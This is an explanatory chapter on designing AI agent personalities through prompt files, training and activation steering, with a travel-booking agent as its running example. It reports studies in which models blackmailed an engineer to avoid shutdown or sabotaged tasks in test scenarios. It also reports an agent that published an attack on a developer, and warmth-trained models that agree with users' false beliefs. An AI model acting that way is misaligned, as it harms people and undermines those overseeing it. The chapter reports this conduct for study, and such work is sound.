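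Free text, as in SOUL.md, has no fixed structure. It suits voice and attitude, which are hard to express as scores, but makes agents difficult to compare. The table shows how conscientiousness might look in each format for the travel agent.

| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | "You are very conscientious and reliable." | Quick to write | Leaves the behaviour open; without degrees, newer models tend towards extremes |
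| Questionnaire statements | "I am very dependable. I am rarely careless." | Expresses degrees of a trait | Long, and mostly irrelevant to the task |
| Score with rules | "Conscientiousness 5: look up refund terms before proposing a fare." | The designer can count the behaviour | The rules are only one reading of the score |
| Free text | "Check the boring details. A cheap seat on the wrong day is no bargain." | Conveys voice and attitude | Hard to compare, and easily mixes manner with conduct |

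### Cautious Guardian and Decision Builder

In *Personality-Driven AI Agents* (2026), Amazon researchers Garg, M and DeLaPena tested trait scores with rules on a working coding agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote two profiles, scoring each trait from 1 to 5. "Cautious Guardian" had 2 for openness, 5 for conscientiousness, 2 for extraversion, 3 for agreeableness and 4 for neuroticism. "Decision Builder" had 4, 3, 4, 3 and 2 for the same traits. The baseline version had no personality text.

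Below the scores, each profile described how the agent should behave. Cautious Guardian was to propose one low-risk approach, give four or five steps for checking the result, ask how much risk the user would accept, and wait for directions. Decision Builder was to propose two or three approaches, recommend one, suggest two or three checks, and take the lead. The profiles also covered particular moments in the conversation, such as when the user asked for smaller changes. Cautious Guardian was then to agree readily, and Decision Builder was to negotiate.

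Fourteen professional software developers, with an average of 6.2 years' experience, each used all three versions in varying order. They refactored code, which means making it easier to read and maintain without changing what it does. All 42 sessions ended with code that passed its tests. The personalities therefore did no obvious damage, but because every version completed the task, the result can't show whether one of them does better work.

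A researcher then counted five kinds of behaviour in the transcripts.

| Average per session | Baseline | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives proposed | 2.21 | 1.07 | 2.64 |
| Validation steps | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 3.07 | 6.79 | 2.71 |
| Questions asked | 1.93 | 3.36 | 1.71 |
| Statements about risk | 2.21 | 5.64 | 2.71 |

The differences are large, and Garg and colleagues take them as evidence that Big Five traits can be put into practice in a coding agent. However, the differences match the written rules more closely than the traits. The rule for Cautious Guardian was one approach and four or five checks, and it averaged 1.07 approaches and 5.00 checks. The rule for Decision Builder was two or three approaches, and it averaged 2.64 approaches. The researchers measured extraversion by the number of questions asked, but the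 introverted Cautious Guardian asked about twice as many as the extraverted Decision Builder, because its profile included an instruction to ask them. No version had only the trait scores or only the rules, so the study can't show that the scores had any effect.

Decision Builder also behaved much like the baseline, so much of its behaviour was probably the agent's default. It gave slightly fewer validation steps and expressed slightly less uncertainty, but made somewhat more statements about risk, probably because one of its rules was to identify the main risks.

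The developers noticed some of the differences. On a five-point scale, they rated Cautious Guardian highest for signalling risks (4.14, compared with 2.07 for the baseline) and for thoroughness (4.21). One developer said it "kept asking about risks". They rated Decision Builder highest for exploring options (4.29). They did not reliably distinguish the versions by how proactive or collaborative they were, even though the profiles had opposite rules about taking the lead.

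Of the 14 developers, seven preferred Decision Builder, three preferred Cautious Guardian and one preferred the baseline. One had no clear preference, and two rated all three options poorly. Four developers lost trust in Decision Builder because they found its confidence reckless, and three found Cautious Guardian's thoroughness excessive. Average trust was 3.93 for Cautious Guardian, 3.43 for the baseline and 3.36 for Decision Builder, but the differences were not statistically significant.

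The developers who lost trust may have had good reason. The researchers wrote Decision Builder's profile so that, if a user asked how sure it was that the code still worked, it would begin its reply with "I'm confident this preserves behavior" and then give a reason. They wrote this before the agent had seen any code. An equivalent profile for a travel-booking agent would have it call every fare a good deal.

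Garg and colleagues recommend moderate conscientiousness as a default because trust in the Cautious Guardian profile varied less between users than trust in the Decision Builder profile. Their data are not enough to support this. Cautious Guardian had the maximum conscientiousness score rather than a moderate one, and the two profiles differed on four traits at once, so the comparison can't show which trait affected trust. Ratings of the baseline were also slightly more consistent than those of either profile.

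The researchers call the study exploratory. All 14 developers came from one company and did one kind of task in short sessions. The researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The 29% figure represents four of the 14 developers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to more than half. The study shows that a confident profile can make some users lose trust in an agent, but it provides a poor estimate of how often that happens.

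### OpenClaw's advice

SOUL.md is one of several files that OpenClaw loads into the prompt when a session starts. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and behavioural boundaries, while AGENTS.md holds the operating rules and is the main file governing behaviour. Other files hold the agent's name, its notes on tools and its long-term memory. By default, OpenClaw cuts off any file after 20,000 characters.

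OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends a much shorter file. It suggests including tone, opinions, brevity, humour, boundaries and bluntness, and leaving out life stories and security policies. Its examples of good rules include having a take, skipping filler and calling out bad ideas early. It counts "maintain professionalism at all times" as a bad rule that produces "mush". This is good advice for the same reason that the three travel lines are better than "conscientious". Anyone can check whether a reply opens with filler, but people will disagree about whether it was professional.

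The guide also usefully separates manner from conduct. It puts voice, stance and style in SOUL.md and operating rules in AGENTS.md, and adds that personality is "not permission to be sloppy".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly tells developers to define an assistant's personality, meaning how it sounds, separately from its collaboration style. The blog gu-log (2026) explains that collaboration style covers when the assistant asks questions, makes assumptions and checks its work. It gives "You are a friendly and proactive assistant" as an example of what to avoid. Rewriting that line to make the assistant sound more formal may also make it less proactive.

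Neither company keeps the two fully apart in its own templates. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reproduces a prompt layout that puts collaboration style under the heading "Personality", next to tone. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* says that a personality in the system prompt helps control "decision-making style" as well as length and structure. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance to ChatGPT users that personality is only style and tone.

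OpenClaw's default SOUL.md also mixes manner and conduct. One line bans openings such as "Great question!", which is purely a matter of manner. Other lines concern conduct, such as trying to work things out before asking the user, and being careful with emails and public posts but bold with reading and organising. For the travel agent, the instruction to try before asking could matter more than any instruction about tone.

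The mixture causes a problem when the user changes the voice. OpenClaw offers a "Molty prompt" that users can paste into a conversation to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. The new file should give the agent strong opinions, stop it from hedging, keep its answers brief, and allow jokes and well-placed swearing. The agent should also delete every rule that sounds corporate, including anything that might appear in an employee handbook.

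The default SOUL.md includes the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." The line could appear in an employee handbook, so an agent that followed the request literally could delete it while trying to sound less stuffy. A standard installation would still have the rule in the default AGENTS.md, but an operator who had written it only in SOUL.md might not notice that it was gone.

The ban on hedging has a similar side effect. In the cancelled-trip example, the correct answer is a hedge, "It depends on whether the airline will rebook you for free". An agent instructed to commit to an opinion could say "Buy the seat" instead. OpenClaw does not report any test of how the rewrite affects an agent's actions.

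Other projects have copied the wording. The SOUL.md of a research agent described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) contains the lines about strong opinions and swearing nearly word for word, but ends with an instruction not to modify the file. OpenClaw's default has only the weaker instruction to tell the user about any changes to the file. Neither instruction can stop an agent from editing a file it has permission to edit.

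### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) compared the effects of SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and the model. The Columbia University researchers ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network like Reddit for AI agents. The software woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent. In every session, the agent was meant to follow the same routine, which included replying to comments, reading new posts, commenting on some, and writing a post if it had something to say.

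One agent, the control, used OpenClaw's default files and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others differed from it only in SOUL.md:

- Oracle was to speak rarely, in single precise sentences, and never ask questions.
- Explainer was to unpack every idea fully, with examples and headings.
- Contrarian was to voice the perspective that nobody else had offered.
- Mirror was to adopt the tone and words of whoever it was talking to.

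Another four kept the default files but ran on different models. The last four had extra operating rules in AGENTS.md. Maverick and Drifter were free to act on their own judgement, while Sentinel (unrelated to Meta's agent of that name) and Ghost were told to be cautious and stay silent when in doubt. Drifter and Ghost were also told not to keep any memory between sessions.

The researchers measured the average length of each agent's posts and comments, and the number of Moltbook communities it took part in. They also calculated a contradiction rate, the number of phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" per 100 sentences.

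| Agent | What differed | Words per post or comment | Contradiction rate | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.9 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | SOUL.md | 9.3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | SOUL.md | 261.5 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | SOUL.md | 122.1 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | SOUL.md | 84.3 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 20.2 | 1 |
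| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | AGENTS.md | 89.0 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Sentinel | AGENTS.md | 84.5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Drifter | AGENTS.md | 66.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Ghost | AGENTS.md | 93.2 | 7.0 | 11 |

SOUL.md produced the widest range in length, from 9.3 to 261.5 words, and the highest contradiction rate. In their summary, Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence on behaviour, but they later conclude that no single layer dominates everywhere.

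The range was wide largely because some of the files were extreme. The researchers had practically ordered Oracle to write one sentence and Explainer to write several paragraphs. Without those two, the personality agents averaged between 84 and 122 words, a narrower range than the 96 to 216 words that came from changing the model alone. With a milder profile, the choice of model may affect length more than the profile does.

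A profile may also need revision when its model changes. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2, for example, tells developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra tends to write more concisely by default. Developers also risk crediting a profile for behavior it didn't cause. Oracle was instructed never to ask questions and asked none, but GPT 5.4 also asked none without that instruction.

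The operating rules had smaller effects on length, and some of the vaguer ones seem to have had no effect. Ghost and Sentinel were both told to prefer short responses and to think carefully before joining new communities. Ghost still wrote slightly more per comment than the control, and it took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent, while Sentinel took part in four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost, with no memory, could not settle into favourite communities. That is plausible, but Drifter had no memory either and took part in only five.

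One agent per condition is too few to tell such explanations apart from chance. The 400 sessions don't solve this, because most agents carried memories from one session to the next and could settle early into a habit. If Sonnet 4.6 happened to start in the General community, it may have stayed there out of habit. A second Sonnet agent with the same files might have taken part in six communities.

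The wake-up message also differed between groups. The control and personality agents received instructions to behave according to SOUL.md, and the agents with extra rules received instructions to behave according to AGENTS.md. The message for agents on other models didn't mention either file. Some of the differences from the control may therefore come from the wording of the message.

The study also measured mostly how the agents wrote, using length, questions, hedging and contradiction words. The contradiction rate is a rough measure, since "small but useful" counts as a contradiction. The closest measure of what the agents did is the number of communities. The results don't include how often each agent posted, so we can't tell whether Oracle posted rarely or just wrote short posts. None of the agents had to decide whether to spend someone's money or ask for permission. The researchers didn't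 let the agents edit SOUL.md, to prevent the kind of drift seen in MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software developer.

Wilson and colleagues changed one layer at a time, so they couldn't observe how an agent behaves when a bold SOUL.md is combined with a cautious AGENTS.md. The travel agent needs this test because, under OpenClaw's division, its three conscientious lines belong in AGENTS.md, while the default SOUL.md still advises trying things before asking. When a non-refundable fare has ten minutes left, the two files conflict. The designer can keep the three lines fixed, swap in several voices, and count how often the agent buys without approval. If the count stays at zero for every voice, that is some evidence that the approval rule holds whatever the agent sounds like, at least on that model.

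## Training and steering traits inside the model

A personality profile is text that anyone with access to the file can delete, line by line, and the model may not follow the lines that remain. A developer who doesn't want a trait to depend on this text can work inside the model, using training or activation steering. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activation steering adjusts the results the model calculates from those weights as it writes, without changing the weights themselves.

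### Character training

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company turned a list of traits into training data for its Claude 3 models. The traits were first-person statements, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude wrote messages a user might send that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. It then read the traits, wrote several answers to each message and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores answers, and used that model to train Claude towards the traits.

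Researchers checked closely how each trait changed Claude's behaviour, though people did not rate its answers. They wanted to nudge Claude towards the traits rather than give it rules it could never break. According to Anthropic, AI assistants seem to behave in human-like ways by default, and training adds traits such as warmth and good character.

Anthropic did not disclose the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete recipe of their own and tried it on three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. It has four steps:

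1. Write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. Show the constitution to a larger model, the teacher, and have it answer many prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution.
3. Train the small model so that the teacher's answers become more probable and its own original answers less so.
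4. Have the trained model write 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and hold 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Then train it on these as well.

After training, the model no longer needs the constitution in its prompt. Maiya and colleagues made 11 personas this way, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones.

To test how firmly the personas held, the researchers told the models to stop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then guessed the persona from each answer. Models given their persona through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models stayed in character best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model had to continue from it. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 (1 is perfect) on these continuations, compared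 with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had skipped the fourth step. The texts a model writes about itself therefore seem to make its persona more stable, though the researchers don't know why.

Questionnaires are poor evidence of how models behave, so each model instead had to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer a user in that style without naming its choice. A judge model then worked out which trait it had picked. Training with the loving constitution made the three models' preferences much more similar, raising their average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

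These traits mostly affect how the model speaks. In an example from Maiya and colleagues, a user asked where to buy steroids, and every trained version of Llama declined to help. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. The study included no tasks with tools, so its results can't show whether a trained persona would change what an agent buys.

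The paper reports that training did not reduce general ability, except in the harmful persona, but its own figures show some declines with other personas. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with a persona meant to tell hard truths for the good of humanity. The loving Llama's score barely changed and the loving Gemma's improved, so the effect depends on the model.

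### From trained character to conduct

Anthropic has tested whether character training affects what an agent does. In one of its fictional scenarios, an agent with access to company email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and good behaviour in conversation did not fully carry over to an agent that could send emails.

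Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, this only reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the AI also explained its values while resisting reduced the rate to about 3%.

A third dataset was even more efficient, although it contained no tools and no temptation for the AI. In its conversations, a user faced the ethical dilemma, and Claude gave careful advice based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out Claude's intended character. This dataset did as well as a set of temptation transcripts 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote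 its answers to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful actions went back up to 19%.

Training on conversation can change an agent's conduct, at least when the conversation contains reasons. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit lasted through later rounds of training. However, all the tests used dramatic situations, so they did not measure whether a model would, for example, ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not rule out harmful actions elsewhere.

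Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in the sabotage test more often when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude. The model's character was weaker under a different name, though character is supposed to persist across personas. The researchers measured this before applying their new training, so later models may differ. An operator who calls the travel agent "Max" should still run its safety tests under that name.

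### Finding a direction and adding it

Steering needs no training at all. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, and pushing the activations that way makes the trait stronger. A persona vector is a direction of this kind that a researcher derives from a written description of the trait. The procedure for a trait such as flattery goes like this:

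1. Write one instruction to be flattering, another to be frank, and a set of questions.
2. Have the model answer the questions under each instruction.
3. Pick a layer, and average its activations over all the flattering answers and over all the frank ones.
4. Subtract the frank average from the flattering average. The result is the vector v.
5. Run the model without either instruction, and add a multiple of v to that layer's activations at every step.

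The last step is usually written as

h' = h + αv

where h is the layer's original activations, h' is the steered version and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two flattering answers have average activations of (5, 1) and (7, 3), and two frank answers have (2, 2) and (4, 4). The group averages are (6, 2) and (3, 3), so their difference is v = (3, −1). When the travel agent is describing a hotel, the layer's activations are (4, 5). Adding αv with α = 0.5 gives (4, 5) + 0.5 × (3, −1) = (5.5, 4.5), which should make the description slightly more flattering. With α = −1, the activations become (1, 6), which should make it franker.

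The vector contains every average difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. If the flattering answers were also longer, adding it will probably make the agent wordier.

A developer can also use v to monitor a trait during training, without adding it to the activations. Maiya and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that persona vectors can do this. The simplest measure is how far the activations extend along v, which is (h · v) ÷ |v|. For activations of (4, 5), that is (4 × 3 − 5 × 1) ÷ √10, or about 2.2. If the average activations on the same questions have moved to (6, 4) after a week of training, the value is about 4.4. This increase gives the developer reason to suspect that the model is becoming more flattering, perhaps before any user complains.

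### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) reports the broadest test of persona vectors so far. The researchers built vectors for 53 traits in two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they raised α in steps from 0 to 2.5 while a model judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

A trait counted as "natural" if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. The few remaining traits were "intractable", because steering barely changed their scores or the method failed to produce a usable vector.

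| Group | Traits | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Natural in gpt-oss-20b | Average gain, Qwen3-8B | Average gain, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy | 17 | 6 | 6 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Generic, such as sarcasm | 19 | 3 | 7 | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Primary teaching, such as patience | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b both showed all nine agentic traits by default: resourceful, opportunistic, context-aware, adaptable, collaborative, autonomous, goal-oriented, curious and ethical. Steering hardly changed these traits. It changed hyperbole most, by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. It also had some of its largest effects on impoliteness and hallucination (made-up facts) in Qwen3-8B, and on playfulness, excessive validation and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are better for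 examining a model than for controlling it.

The audit doesn't prove that steering can change an agent's manner but not its conduct. A model that starts at 92 out of 100 for autonomy can gain at most eight points, however strong the vector is. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer traits downwards, so their data don't show whether a negative α would make an agent less autonomous, which is the effect the designer of a cautious travel agent would need.

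The agentic questions asked the models how they would proceed in a described situation. The models had no tools and took no actions, so a high score means only that a model's answers sounded like those of a capable agent. Some of the scores also look suspicious because both models rated high on traits that seem to conflict. Both counted as autonomous, which the audit defines as working without prompting, and as collaborative, which includes asking for input. Both also counted as opportunistic, which carries a risk of cutting corners, and as ethical. The bold and cautious travel agents differ on these points, but the judge may have given high marks to any answer that sounded competent. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the two models tested, so it was grading its own answers.

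Most personality profiles combine several traits, and steering vectors don't always combine well. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs of the 19 generic traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened in the remaining 40. All 40 of those pairs involved two steerable traits, and angry, impolite and sarcastic appeared in many of them.

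Strong steering can also make the text less coherent. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama to be sarcastic and asked it about vaccines, it replied in capital letters and very long hyphenated phrases, whereas the version trained to be sarcastic was rude in clear sentences. Across all their personas, a model judge rated the trained models' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the underlying model.

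### What happened when researchers trained warmth

Training a model to have one trait may also give it others. The best-known evidence concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same facts. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

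The researchers gave the original and warm models questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and warmth training raised these by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

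Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and neutral "cold" style. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. With one exception, the warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the problem. Shorter answers didn't explain the warm models' extra errors either, since the average increase was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

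In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth explains the drop in accuracy. They note that the original study had no neutral control, in which a model trains on the same conversations unchanged. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on unchanged, warm and other versions. Training on the unchanged conversations lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. A DeepSeek-R1 model's general knowledge score fell from 0.49 to 0.44 with the warm version and to 0.35 with the unchanged one. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions.

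A cold control doesn't fully answer this serious objection, because a terse style may have offset damage from the conversations. However, Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their Llama and Qwen models were much smaller than the three in the cold control. Heavy training may harm a small model whatever its tone, while light training harms a larger one mainly when the tone is warm.

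The paper's second experiment gives stronger evidence against warmth than its title suggests. It used 4,803 prompts that resembled the tests, with two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task, so it was direct for mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the earlier damage disappeared with both sets. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm answers lowered the honesty score of all three models, in Llama's case from 0.50 to 0.27. Each model scored higher with the matched tones than with the warm answers. Both sets used the same prompts, so a mismatch with the test can't explain that difference, although the firm answers may have taught the models to disagree. Reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy also weakened factual recall and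 honesty.

The cause is unclear, but the practical lesson for the travel agent is fairly clear. A user might write, "Awful week. This fare's refundable, isn't it?" about a fare that is nonrefundable. A model that has learned to be warm in every situation may be more likely to say yes, and the user may then approve a purchase they would have refused. Neither team tested agents with tools. Looking up the refund terms first should help an agent answer correctly.

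Prompts can have similar side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in the system prompt also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than training did. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a system prompt that put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven of them more often failed to give users validation that they deserved.

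### How one personality's goblins spread

A trained trait can also appear where nobody asked for it. ChatGPT's personality menu used to include Nerdy, a playful and enthusiastic mentor. During training, OpenAI rewarded answers that fitted this personality when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words.

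ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, so users couldn't avoid the habit by choosing another personality. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's answers as training data, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

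The goblin mentions were only a matter of style, consistent with OpenAI's assurance that a personality affects only style and tone, but they also reached people who had never selected Nerdy. OpenAI reports no case of a change in an agent's actions spreading this way, but it might happen if, for example, a reward for a decisive persona happened to favour answers that skip a confirmation. Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, whereas a developer would have to look for skipped confirmations in records of the agent's actions.

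### Choosing between a prompt, training and steering

The three methods suit different people and different jobs.

| | Personality profile in the prompt | Training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | Ends when someone edits the text; often gives way if a user tells the model to drop the role | Holds best under pressure and can carry over to later models | Lasts while the software keeps adding the vector; reliability varies by model |
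| Precision | Can name an exact action, though the model may not take it | Shapes general tendencies, which can spread | Has an adjustable strength, but can bring in other traits or garble the text |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can edit the prompt | The model's developer, or anyone with downloadable weights or a fine-tuning service | Anyone who runs the model and can reach its activations |
| Inspection | Anyone with access can read it | Requires tests of behaviour, or a search of the training data | The strength is visible, but the vector is a list of unlabelled numbers |

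Access often determines which method an operator can use. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't steer it, because the activations stay on the provider's computers. Training is sometimes possible, as when Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Steering takes less data than training, but Zeng and colleagues still needed up to about 13 hours on a specialised processor to test one trait thoroughly.

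For a rule such as getting approval before a non-refundable purchase, a written instruction is the most precise of the three methods, and the designer can test it line by line. Training is better suited to situations that nobody anticipated. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same persona can differ in safety depending on how a developer installed it, so a designer who moves a persona from one method to another should repeat the safety tests.

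OpenAI used both training and prompting to stop its models from bringing up goblins. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. So OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. Anyone who reads it can guess what went wrong, which they couldn't do by looking at the weights, but it only hides the habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references back.

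## Reasons for choosing one trait over another

The same methods can give an agent opposite traits, so a designer should have some other reason for choosing between them. A developer can train the travel agent to be cautious or bold, and an operator can write either word into its profile. The choice affects the user, since a cautious agent may lose them a seat and a bold one may waste a fare.

There are five main kinds of reason for choosing one trait over another. Users may prefer the trait, or it may suit a particular person or task. The duties of anyone who acts for someone else may require it, or it may be part of good character in general. Some researchers also argue that agents should show as little personality as possible.

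### What users prefer

The simplest reason for giving an agent a trait is that people like it:

1. An agent exists to serve its user.
2. Users know best what they like to work with.
3. The agent should therefore have the traits its users prefer.

OpenAI now takes roughly this position on style. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, listed many personality traits and made some easier to override than others (OpenAI, 2025). Curiosity and "rational optimism" were user-level defaults, which a user or developer could switch off only by asking explicitly. Warmth, directness and a professional tone were guidelines, which the context could also override. For example, a user who opened with "yooooooooo" would get a casual reply without having to request one.

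A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version of the document organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't assume that the user wants this just because they would enjoy hearing it.

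OpenAI has good reason to make that exception, because people like to hear their own opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk to AI assistants with various personalities and opinions. The participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy, though agreement is poor evidence that an assistant deserves trust. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

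A defender of the preference argument can reply that a momentary reaction isn't a considered preference. Few people would choose an agent that tells them a non-refundable fare is refundable, even if they enjoy its company. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument harder to use, because the designer can no longer rely on ratings and has to work out what users would want if they knew how the agent behaved.

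A user's preference is usually reason enough to choose a trait that affects only the agent's manner. If a user wants jokes in their booking confirmations, the agent can include them. Preferences also differ, as they did among the 14 developers in Garg and colleagues' study, so it makes sense to offer a choice of voices. Preference is a weaker reason for traits that affect what the agent buys, and weaker still when a third party is worse off as a result.

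### When the user is about to make a mistake

Suppose a user writes, "Book the Grand, it's next to the client's office, and please don't argue." The agent has the client's address and can see that the Grand is in another city. The user doesn't want an argument, but also wants to stay near the office. They made that request on the assumption that they were right about the hotel. Telling them the Grand is in another city is therefore consistent with their preferences, even though it goes against what they wrote.

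The case is different when a user knows the facts and still makes a choice that looks unwise. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage that gives the example of an angry email the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but the decision stays with the user, and the model must not act on a guess that they will change their mind.

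This policy is sensible when the choice mainly affects the user. An agent may be justified in carrying out a bad decision because the user prefers it, but that preference is rarely a good reason to withhold a relevant fact.

The policy assumes the user is there to answer, which isn't true in the cancelled-trip example. If the agent buys the seat, it acts on a prediction of what the user would want. If it waits, the offer expires and the user loses the choice anyway. Standing instructions can help, but they also need interpretation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Changed details are a common sign of fraud, and a user who approved automatic payments was probably thinking of ordinary bills.

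The Model Spec also tells the model not to store a one-off request as a lasting preference, as KIberblick explains. For example, if a user once said "just buy it" about a train ticket, the model should still ask before buying a flight.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The bill example is arguably one of these, since nearly everyone would want the agent to ask. A harder case would be a bill from the usual supplier, with the usual bank details, that is 20% higher than last month's.

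### Fit with the person

A designer can also choose traits by their results:

1. Agents with certain traits do better work with certain people or on certain tasks.
2. Designers can find out which combinations work.
3. They should therefore choose the traits that fit, even if users would have picked others.

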